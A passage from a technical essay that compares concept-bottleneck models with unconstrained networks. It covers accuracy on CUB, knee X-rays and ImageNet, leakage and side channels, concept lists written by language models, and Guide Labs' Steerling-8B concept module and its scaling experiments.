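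The results on symmetry refute the claim that built-in structure must become a handicap, but they don't show that a list of concepts is safe. Rotational symmetry rules out only predictions that contradict physics, so it cannot raise the lowest error a model can reach on a task that obeys it. Convolution is nearly as safe, because moving a beak to another part of a photograph doesn't change what it is. A list of bird attributes can rule out predictors that would have been right, such as one that separates crows from blackbirds by size, if size is not on the list. The results suggest judging each structure by whether its assumption is true and how much it excludes.

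### Structure that is hard to train

In *The Bittersweet Lesson*, Miles Cranmer, who works on machine learning for physics, offers a rival explanation for why structured models lose: built-in structure can make optimisation harder. Training adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce the loss. A constraint removes some of the directions those steps can take. Even if a good solution exists within the constraint, training may get stuck before reaching it, at a point that an unconstrained network could get around.

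This would weaken the case that people chose the wrong structure. The data-processing inequality limits what a model could do with ideal training, whereas optimisation trouble limits what it does with its actual training. Optimisation trouble would appear in the scaling equation as a larger *A*, a smaller *a*, or an apparent floor that a better training method could lower.

The history of convolution fits this explanation fairly well, since ConvNeXt kept the assumption but changed much of the surrounding design and training. The evidence on symmetry is mixed. In *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, Xie and Smidt note that several studies found small benefits from relaxing equivariance during training, and ask whether the constraint creates a fundamental obstacle or only requires different settings. But in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, the networks with the most symmetry improved fastest, so the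 constraint's benefits outweighed any difficulty it added to training.

The two explanations call for different remedies. To tell which one applies to a concept layer, one can give the final step the true concept labels instead of the network's estimates. If accuracy is still poor, the problem is in the concept list or the final step, and training the concept detectors for longer will not help. In the bird example, the crow and the blackbird would be indistinguishable even with perfect labels. If accuracy is high, the list is adequate and the problem is in learning to detect the concepts.

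Even if the problem is optimisation, a structure that nobody knows how to train well still produces a worse model, and its builders may drop it for that reason. Better training methods could fix this problem, but they could not recover information that a concept layer has discarded.

### Effect and purpose

The reply that a concept layer is there for inspection runs together two descriptions that a design can satisfy independently.

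A capability-limiting prior is an assumption that lowers the best performance a model can reach, which raises *L*∞, or slows its improvement with more computation, which reduces *a*. If an assumption only increases *A*, the model needs more computation to reach the same performance, but the assumption is not capability-limiting in this sense. A legibility constraint is defined by its purpose, which is to let people inspect or correct the model, rather than by its effect on performance.

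One company might adopt the two-concept bird model because regulators want to see why it predicts a particular species. Another might adopt the same model because its engineers believe that beaks and breasts are the best way to identify birds. Only the first company has imposed a legibility constraint, but both models reach at most 75% accuracy.

A legibility constraint and a limit on performance can also occur separately. The LSTM's fixed-length memory limits scaling, but nobody introduced it to make the network readable. Adding the concept "larger than a pigeon" to the bird model leaves the layer as a legibility constraint, but the layer no longer lowers the best possible accuracy. The effect also depends on the task, since the original two concepts are sufficient if the model never has to recognise a blackbird but become a limit once the task includes blackbirds.

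An appeal to purpose therefore cannot refute premise 2, because it doesn't recover lost information or improve an exponent. It may justify accepting a loss if inspection is valuable enough, but the model's builders still need to know which kind of loss they are accepting. A company can budget for a compute penalty of 1.5, whereas a higher floor puts it at a disadvantage that will grow for as long as its competitors keep scaling.

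## Concept bottlenecks compared with unconstrained image classifiers

Any loss in performance from a concept layer is easiest to measure in image classification, where researchers can train the same network with and without one. Koh and colleagues did this in 2020 on two tasks. The first was identifying bird species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes as concepts. The second was grading arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

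### Birds and knees

They trained the concept network *g* and the final step *f* in three ways. In independent training, both parts learn from people's concept labels, so *f* meets *g*'s mistakes only when the finished model is in use. In sequential training, *f* learns from *g*'s estimates instead and can adjust to its usual mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

task loss + *λ* × concept loss

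where *λ* sets how much the concepts count. With a small *λ*, the network can move a concept's value away from its label whenever that helps with the answer. With *λ* = 0 it is an ordinary network.

| Model | Wrong species on CUB | Error in knee grade (root mean square, grades 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
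| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On the X-rays, all three bottlenecks were at least as accurate as the ordinary network, and the sequential one matched it with about a quarter of the training data. But this task suits a bottleneck unusually well, because radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade, so the concepts come close to defining it.

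Bird attributes don't define a species in that way, and on CUB the independent and sequential bottlenecks made between six and seven more mistakes per hundred photographs than the ordinary network. Joint training cut the difference to 2.4. The attribute labels were probably useful, because a network that had to predict the attributes but could ignore them when naming the species made the fewest mistakes on birds (last row of the table). KataGo's ownership predictions help it in much the same way.

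The bottleneck also did better when the training data were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as forest paths, and then switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2%. Many species share an attribute like "red wing", so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues designed the experiment to produce this problem, and a different list of concepts might not have helped.

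### Concept lists written by language models

Few datasets have concept labels as detailed as CUB's. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) get around this by adding a bottleneck to an already trained network. For "stripes", for example, they collect 50 pairs of pictures with and without stripes, which can come from another dataset, and find the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates the two groups. A new image's position along that direction becomes its value for "stripes". If the network is CLIP, its text encoder can supply the direction from the word alone.

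On CUB, this bottleneck scored 58.8% against 61.2% for the original network. With only eight concepts, it scored 0.947 against the original's 0.963 at separating malignant from benign skin lesions, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The paper says it also matched the original on a second collection of lesions, but it scored 0.736 there against the original's 0.821. The largest loss was on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 everyday categories, where the bottleneck scored 52.0% with 170 concepts and the original network scored 70.1%. Replacing those concepts with 527 described in words raised the bottleneck's score to 60.0%.

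In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to generate concepts. They prompted it to list the most important features for recognising each category, the things usually seen around it and the broader groups it belongs to. A program removed concepts that were too long, too similar to each other or to a category's name, or hard to detect in the images. CLIP's estimates of how well each concept fits each image replaced human labels. The final step uses only 25 to 35 concepts per category so that people can understand it.

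| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary network | Ordinary network with an equally sparse final step | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CUB | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The bottleneck lost between 2.4 and 5 points of accuracy, partly because its final layer was sparse. On three of the five datasets, an ordinary network with an equally sparse final layer did worse than the bottleneck.

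*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) went further in the same direction, using 500 GPT-3 sentences per category, which cost about 20 cents per category. It kept CLIP frozen and trained only one linear layer, which took less than a minute per pass through ImageNet.

These methods weaken one argument for abandoning concept layers, the cost of human labour. They also make it less clear what counts as a hand-specified concept. A model, rather than a person, chose "indicator lights" as a concept for recognising a modem, but that model was trained on human writing, and the vocabulary it supplied stays fixed once the bottleneck is built.

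### Random words do nearly as well

High accuracy would be evidence in favour of human concepts if it depended on them. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on CUB by replacing GPT-3's attributes with random English words. A classifier using 512 random words was as accurate as one using 512 attributes.

The explanation is simple algebra. Suppose the image network produces a list of numbers *a*. Many recent bottlenecks multiply it by a grid of weights *W*₁ to get concept values, then multiply those by another grid *W*₂ to get a score for each category. The result is

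*W*₂(*W*₁*a*) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*a* = *Wa*

which is an ordinary linear classifier. If there are enough concepts, training can choose *W*₂ so that *W* is whatever classifier works best, and it makes little difference what the concepts are called. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, but the network beneath it, ResNet-50, supplies only 2,048 numbers. That "bottleneck" is more than twice as wide as what feeds it, and only the sparse final step restricts it.

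In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built linear bottlenecks from strings of random letters and from the vocabulary of Roman law. Both scored above 85% on ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 categories. When they put a non-linear layer between the image features and the concept values, the choice of concepts began to affect accuracy, and irrelevant concepts lowered it by about 25 points.

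A bottleneck can have fewer dimensions than the network's features and still preserve nearly all their information. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a network's features vary in only *m* independent ways, *m* random measurements are normally enough to reconstruct them, just as *m* equations can determine *m* unknowns. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks made of random directions did about as well as those with the same number of meaningful concepts, and adding more random directions brought accuracy close to that of the network without a bottleneck.

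The concepts' meaning mattered more when the list was short. In Yan and colleagues' test, accuracy with random words fell sharply at 64 concepts, while 32 well-chosen attributes did about as well as a much larger set. Good accuracy with a short list is therefore better evidence that the concepts' meaning matters than a slightly higher score with a long one.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested directly whether concept values match their names, using artificial pictures of a single shape with a known colour and texture. They replaced the trained final step with the correct rule for getting from concepts to the 36 categories. If the concept values match their names, the model should still classify the pictures correctly. A bottleneck that had learned its concepts from visually different images was right 100% of the time with its own final step, but only 21% with the correct rule. One that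 used labels from Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from a written description, fell from 100% to 4%, where guessing would give about 3%.

Poor labels don't always have this effect. When the researchers added random errors to a quarter of the correct labels, the model still scored 98% with the correct rule, because the errors averaged out. Grounding DINO's errors were systematic. The test was also difficult for Grounding DINO because it had learned from natural photographs, and the test images were geometric shapes on white backgrounds.

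### Leakage and residual channels

All these models recover accuracy through leakage. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) shows that even an untrained concept layer can leak, and proposes limiting how many concepts the final step can use for each category.

A residual channel, also called a side channel, deliberately lets a model use information beyond its concepts, which leakage does by accident. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one after freezing the concept-based part of their model, so that it would only correct what the concepts had missed. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original network's 70.1%. They report that the channel changes predictions mainly when the concept-based part is wrong, but with 170 concepts on CIFAR-100, that part is wrong about half the time.

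In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measured how much such models depend on their side channels. They replaced the channel's contents with a value independent of the image, then counted how often the model gave the same answer. They also rounded every concept value to yes or no, which removes the fine gradations through which information often leaks.

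Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even in a task where they had to add two handwritten digits and the concepts, the identities of the digits, fully determined the sum. Debot and Marra then added a penalty during training for any difference between the answers with and without the channel. On photographs of celebrities, with concepts such as grey hair and a beard, the most accurate linear model scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, so most of the reliance on the channel had added almost no accuracy. With the penalty, the model's largest weights moved from unnamed variables to named ones.

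The addition task also showed that a model can lose accuracy because its final step is too simple to combine the concepts correctly, whatever concepts are on the list. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express that rule, so a linear final step fails even with perfect concepts, unless a side channel supplies the combination. On the addition task, most models with simple final steps were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. Debot and Marra made one of them nearly perfect on both counts by giving it better rules for combining the concepts.

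### Accuracy with leakage under control

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) states that the best concept bottlenecks "substantially underperform" ordinary networks once researchers control for leakage. The researchers control for it by limiting the number of concepts that matter to a decision. To measure that number, they add up how strongly each concept pushes for or against a category, then count how many concepts are needed to account for 95% of the total. The table shows accuracy when an average of five concepts are needed.

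| Model | CUB | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 76.2% | 79.4% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 62.2% | 61.4% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | – | 64.6% |
| Mechanistic bottleneck | 73.7% | 72.2% | 72.8% |

The label-free bottleneck lost only 2.4 points on CUB in its original test, but it loses almost 19 when the number of concepts is limited. The loss depends on how strict the limit is, though, and averages 5.6 points on CUB and 7.1 on ImageNet over limits from five to thirty concepts.

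The mechanistic bottleneck in the last row is De Santis and colleagues' own design. It takes its concepts from features that a sparse autoencoder finds inside the network. GPT-4.1 names each feature by comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that don't, then labels about 1,000 images for that concept. A new concept layer learns from those labels. People can name these concepts but didn't choose them. With five concepts per decision, the model scores about three points lower than the unconstrained classifier on CUB and four points lower on ImageNet.

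The original VLG-CBM labelled each concept only on images of the category it was meant to describe. If "hooked beak" is marked as present only on parrots, learning the concept is almost the same as learning "parrot". With this method, a model using random words as concepts came close to the ordinary network's accuracy with between one and two concepts per decision. De Santis and colleagues therefore removed the link between concepts and categories before their comparison.

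Their control doesn't eliminate leakage either. The mechanistic bottleneck outperformed random words on CUB when decisions used three to five concepts, but it had little or no advantage above ten. Relying on the named concepts could therefore reduce accuracy by more than three or four points.

Other 2026 results look better for bottlenecks. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts from a trained network, and reports an average accuracy only 0.41 points below that of a linear classifier on the same network. It beat the classifier on several datasets. However, these results only measure accuracy, and earlier bottlenecks that used random words as concepts also achieved good accuracy.

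Tapli and colleagues made their bottleneck non-linear so that irrelevant concepts would hurt its performance, then narrowed the gap through distillation. They trained the final step to reproduce the scores that an ordinary linear classifier gives every category, as well as to pick the right one. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% on ImageNet100, against 91.3% for the classifier, and from 33.6% to 35.4% on Places365, against 47.3%. Tapli and colleagues say the distilled models still need checking for leakage.

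### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Most research on concept bottlenecks has used CUB, and the way its images are labelled affects all of that research. The original labels, each one online worker's judgement of a photograph, were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow photograph gets the label "black wings", even when the wings are hidden.

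Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the two sets of labels and found that they agree only 82% of the time. A model that predicted only the attributes visible in each image should match the majority labels at about that rate, but concept bottlenecks match them about 95% of the time. They can do this by recognising the species first and then predicting its typical attributes, which reverses the order the design is supposed to guarantee.

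Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original labels without images. The best one identified 37.5% of the species, whereas bottlenecks on CUB often exceed 70%. The researchers don't treat 37.5% as a strict limit, because the labels contain mistakes and a photograph can show degrees of redness that a yes-or-no label can't.

To find out where the additional accuracy came from, the researchers limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores.

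| Area each concept score can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Accuracy fell most when the model could no longer see the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the human labels support. The comparison is loose, because the 43% comes from a model trained on majority labels and the 37.5% from individual ones. When trained on individual labels, the restricted model reached only 25%. Small patches also make some concepts, such as the bird's overall shape, harder to detect, so not all of the lost accuracy was leakage. Training the 33-pixel-patch model to name species as well raised its species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

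Even with small patches, concept scores often peaked in the wrong place. With majority labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The head is the best clue to the species, so the model used it to infer the colour of the rest of the bird. Individual labels reduced this bias, and the rates became 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

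The audit also covered concept embedding models, a popular design that gives each concept a list of unnamed numbers as well as a score. These models identified species with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for a classifier that used only their concept scores. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered that concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone who corrects such a score after looking at the bird therefore cannot rely on the prediction changing in a sensible way.

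### Concepts, their number or their detection

The knee X-ray results show that human concepts do not always reduce accuracy. On CUB, the majority labels give each species a unique combination of attributes, so a final step given perfect values could identify every bird's species. The lost accuracy in Koh and colleagues' experiment must therefore have come from errors in estimating the attributes. The error rate was about 3.4% per attribute, or nearly four mistakes per photograph across 112 attributes.

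The individual labels suggest the opposite. The list is badly incomplete if 37.5% is near the limit of what the attributes visible in a photograph can support, but it may be adequate if careless labelling explains the low figure. These data cannot show which explanation is right, because only one worker labelled each photograph. Having several bird experts relabel even a few thousand photographs would help to settle the question.

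Longer concept lists are associated with higher accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with the same image network, accuracy was 52% with 170 concepts, 60% with 527 and 65% with 824. But the methods differed too, and using more random directions also raises accuracy, so the increase doesn't show that the shorter lists lacked important concepts.

The evidence for poor detection is stronger. Tapli and colleagues varied both the model that supplies the concept labels and the image network underneath the bottleneck. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet100 for two of the labelling models, SAIL and SigLIP, which both score how well a text fits an image.

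| Image network | No bottleneck | Bottleneck, SAIL labels | Bottleneck, SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 85.6% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

With ResNet-50, changing only the source of the labels reduced the gap from 5.7 points to 1.2. De Santis and colleagues' results on CUB suggest something similar. At five concepts per decision, the modified VLG-CBM beat the label-free bottleneck by 11 points, although both used concepts written by a language model. Using concepts found in the network added less than five further points.

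The table also bears on the bitter lesson's prediction that a concept layer will hold a system back more as the rest of the system improves. With SigLIP labels, the bottleneck made 14% more errors than the classifier on ResNet-50 and 12% more on Perception Encoder, the strongest network. With SAIL labels, it made 66% and 87% more. This may be a sign of a growing handicap, but the results for DINOv2 and Franca don't fit a steady increase. At this scale, the relative gap in errors for the better-labelled bottleneck stayed about the same despite a large improvement in the underlying network.

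Leakage could produce the same result, because a stronger network gives a leaky bottleneck more information to pass on. Repeating the random-string comparison on each network would distinguish between the two explanations. If the real concepts outperformed the random strings by a wider margin as the networks improved, the concepts would be contributing more to performance.

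## Concept layers trained into language models

A language model needs concepts for almost everything people write about, while a model that identifies birds needs them only for birds. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has more than 33,000 named concepts between its last layer and its output. Steerling's developers claim in their August 2026 technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, that this concept layer adds a small, fixed overhead and becomes easier to understand as models grow. They work for Guide Labs, which sells the system through a product called Clarity, so they have a commercial interest in both claims.

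### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the text, Steerling's 32 layers produce a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers. A final step turns this list into a score, called a logit, for each of about 100,000 possible tokens. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to choose it. Most language models predict only the next token, but Steerling is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks in a 64-token block in any order. Guide Labs has added the same concept module to both kinds of model.

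The module comes just before the final step and splits the hidden state *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The first part, *k*, comes from 33,732 named, known concepts. The module estimates how strongly each concept is present, from 0 to 1, and multiplies that estimate by a learned list of 4,096 numbers that represents the concept. The sum of the results is *k*. The second part, *u*, is calculated the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model forms in training and which nobody named beforehand. The residual, *ε*, is what remains of *h* after subtracting *k* and *u*. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any position.

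The final step is linear, so a token's logit splits in the same way:

logit = *k* · *w* + *u* · *w* + *ε* · *w*

Here *w* is the list of numbers that the final step uses for that token. The known part splits into one term per concept. In an invented example, the logit for "goal" is 4.0, of which 1.5 comes from the concept "football matches", 0.6 from other known concepts, 1.4 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Without the "football matches" term, the logit would be exactly 2.5.

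This arithmetic is exact even if a concept's name is wrong. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The calculation would still give the concept's true effect on the logit, but the name would describe only part of what caused it. The same leakage occurs in image bottlenecks.

The split also applies only to the last step, after all 32 layers have run. Nothing requires those layers to use the named concepts in their calculations. A user can see which concepts raised a word's score but not how the model arrived at those concepts. Guide Labs acknowledges this and says it does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

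### A vocabulary built by software

Guide Labs built most of Steerling's list of tens of thousands of concepts with Atlas, a series of programs that extracts concepts from documents.

1. Atlas cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long. An existing language model, Mistral Small 3.1, gave each chunk about 10 to 15 short tags. A passage about a Pokémon game, for example, received "video-games", "shiny-mechanics" and "informational-guide". This produced about 14 million different tags.
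2. It grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. It then discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags did not fit together well.
3. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, and Atlas merged near-duplicates. About 33,600 concepts remained. Guide Labs added roughly 125 more from fixed lists of tones, demographic groups and categories relevant to AI alignment.
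4. Guide Labs trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label about 11 billion chunks of training text.

To check that the names meant something to people, Guide Labs showed nine annotators the words most typical of a concept, without its name. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. Annotators then rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, names written by other annotators scored 3.50, and deliberately wrong names taken from similar concepts scored below 3.

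The labels on the training text are less reliable than the names. When another language model rated how relevant each label was to its chunk of text, the original labels averaged 3.50 out of 5, and the labels that the smaller model gave to new text averaged 2.94.

Like the GPT-3 concept lists for image bottlenecks, Atlas's concepts are only loosely human-specified. They reflect what the documents contained, so 38% of them are about science. But Guide Labs fixed the list before Steerling's training began, so Sutton's objection to choosing abstractions in advance still applies to the known concepts. The unknown concepts and the residual are meant to carry whatever the list leaves out.

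### Keeping the concepts attached to their names

Steerling's training combines the usual language-modelling loss with three others, all with equal weight.

The concept loss trains the module to recognise the known concepts. A label marks a concept as present somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the module combines its estimates for each token into one for the chunk. If a chunk has three tokens and the module gives a concept a probability of 0.5 at each, the probability that it occurs at least once is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The loss compares this figure with the label.

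The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts do not repeat what the known ones express.

Another safeguard, teacher forcing, gives the final step the correct concept labels early in training, then gradually replaces them with the module's estimates. Without it, the language-modelling loss could cause leakage.

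Guide Labs tested the safeguard on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. In one version, the module's estimates fully replaced the correct labels early in training. In the other, the model kept receiving the correct labels half the time. Both versions performed equally well on language tasks. A language model then rated how well the tokens each concept promoted most strongly matched the concept's name. The first version scored about 2.6 out of 5, and the second about 3.7. A model's concepts can therefore drift from their names without its task performance getting worse.

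If the concepts influence the output, strengthening one should change what the model writes. Guide Labs tested this on 72 random concepts by adding a concept's list of numbers to the hidden states in several layers, a technique called steering. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared and on writing quality. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength.

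Guide Labs attributed this to training Steerling without steering. It then added steering during mid-training, a shorter second run on 150 billion tokens, and the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. The writing was still worse than what the original model produced from a prompt.

### What the residual allows

The residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. When the finished model is in use, its final step therefore receives the same numbers it would without the module. Deleting the module would not change the text Steerling writes, unless a user was steering the model.

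Steerling is therefore not a strict concept bottleneck, and the limit from the data-processing inequality doesn't apply to its named concepts. The module can affect performance only through training, where its losses influence what the model learns. Training also randomly drops part of the residual, which encourages the model to rely on the concepts.

The company described a stricter design eight months earlier. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) defined the hidden state as the sum of known and unknown concepts only, and said that "every prediction must go through concepts". This design has no residual, which could let a prediction bypass the concepts.

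Guide Labs later measured how much the stricter design hurts performance, again using a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the residual lowered accuracy from about 0.36 to 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Guessing among the four options would score 0.25, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing. Its language-modelling loss was also worse throughout training. Guide Labs kept the residual, partly because nobody knew how much the harm would grow in larger models.

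Some of the lost accuracy may have come from compression rather than from using named concepts. The stricter model still had about 101,000 unknown concepts, but to save memory, Guide Labs had compressed the table that represents them. As a result, their combined contribution could vary in at most 256 independent ways, while the hidden state had 2,304 numbers. A model restricted to the known concepts would presumably have lost more accuracy.

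Guide Labs also reports that concepts account for 0.876 of Steerling's predictions, a measure it calls concept contribution. The formula is

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to a token's logit, ignoring its sign. In the "goal" example, the known concepts contribute 2.1, the unknown concepts 1.4 and the residual 0.5, so the concept contribution is 3.5/4.0 = 0.875. If the known concepts contributed 0.1 and the unknown ones 3.4, the result would be the same. The reported 0.876 therefore doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts with names.

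Ignoring the signs can also hide the residual's importance. If the known concepts contributed +3, the unknown concepts −3 and the residual +1, the concept contribution would be about 0.86. Yet the known and unknown concepts would cancel, leaving a logit of 1, equal to the residual's contribution.

### What the scaling experiment measured

To find out whether the module increases loss more as compute grows, Guide Labs trained four families of models: next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the module. Each family included models of several sizes, trained at four compute budgets. For each budget, the researchers estimated the size with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve through the four results. They estimated the loss floor with a separate fit to all the models in a family. The last column gives the floor's 90% confidence interval.

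| Model family | How fast loss falls with computation (exponent) | Estimated floor | Range for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, ordinary | 0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Next-token, with module | 0.070 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion, ordinary | 0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion, with module | 0.072 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

Taken literally, these figures show that the module helps. Ten times the computation lowers loss by 13% for an ordinary next-token model and by 15% for a model with the module. The models with the module also have lower estimated loss floors, so with enough computation they would overtake the ordinary ones.

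Guide Labs does not claim this, and attributes the faster improvement to a bias in the smallest models. Every model used the same concept library, so the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The module therefore held the smallest models back most, and because this effect shrank with size, the models with the module seemed to improve unusually quickly as they grew.

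That explanation is plausible, but it means the fits can't show how the module's effect on performance changes in larger models. Even if the module does less harm as small models grow, it could do more harm as large ones grow. The estimates of the floor are too uncertain to resolve this, because the ranges with and without the module overlap for both kinds of model.

The report's phrase "small, fixed offset" is also misleading, because it refers to a change in the exponents, and the compute penalty is constant only if the exponents are equal. Ismail and colleagues did describe a constant penalty in 2025, when they found nearly parallel curves and called interpretability a "fixed tax". The exponents in the later report differ, so they do not support that description, even though the difference favours the module.

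The experiment also covered a narrower range of computation than the claimed three orders of magnitude. The budgets ranged from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the ordinary models, a factor of about 17, and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for the models with the module, a factor of 31. Only Steerling-8B, which has the module and used 7.6 × 10²² operations, extends the range beyond three orders of magnitude.

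Guide Labs used the small diffusion models with the module to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The fit that included a floor predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. A straight line on a logarithmic scale would have predicted about 2.25. The first prediction is fairly good for a model trained with about 250 times the largest compute budget in the experiment. It suggests that the performance of models with the module is somewhat predictable, but it doesn't show how an ordinary model of the same size would have performed.

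### Steerling-8B against other models

The clearest test would be to train a second model with 8 billion parameters on the same data without the module. The technical report's main results include no such control, and Guide Labs instead compares Steerling-8B with models from other organisations. The main training run took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors, so a control would have roughly doubled the computation. Ismail and colleagues did compare models with and without the module at three sizes, and found almost the same average accuracy on five benchmarks throughout training.

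| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling scores about 11% lower. Guide Labs says those models used 2 to 16 times as much training computation, and that Steerling's result is competitive given that difference.

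Steerling's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K. On the other six benchmarks it averages 52.9, against 54.0 for LLaMA 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after mid-training, which included a large amount of mathematical text. Better data therefore explains the lead at least as well as an efficient design does.

Choices unrelated to its concepts also hurt Steerling's performance. Late in the main training run, Guide Labs hid so many tokens that the model had little context to learn from, and its MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, scored about ten points higher on average, but it also used more computation and different data. These comparisons make it unlikely that the module ruins a model of this size, but they can't show whether it requires 5% more computation or several times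 as much.

The gap was wider between the versions trained to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6, LLaDA 54.7 and LLaMA 3 55.4. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than today's best.

### Whether the concepts become clearer with scale

Guide Labs found that as computation grew in its small models, the concept module recognised concepts more accurately, overlapped less with the unknown concepts, accounted for more of each prediction and matched its concepts' names better. Critics of concept layers expect the opposite, that a more capable model will increasingly bypass its concepts.

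Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models were better at recognising concepts and at keeping the known and unknown parts distinct, while more data mainly improved how well concepts matched their names. The best way to divide a compute budget between model size and data therefore depends on which of these improvements matters most.

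According to the same post, three of the four measures for Steerling-8B came close to the predictions from small models, and the fourth, the independence loss, was better than predicted. The loss was 1.55, where lower is better, compared with a prediction of 2.16 based on total computation alone. But the fit that treated size and data separately, which described the small models much better, predicted 0.62. By that standard, Steerling's known and unknown concepts overlapped far more than expected.

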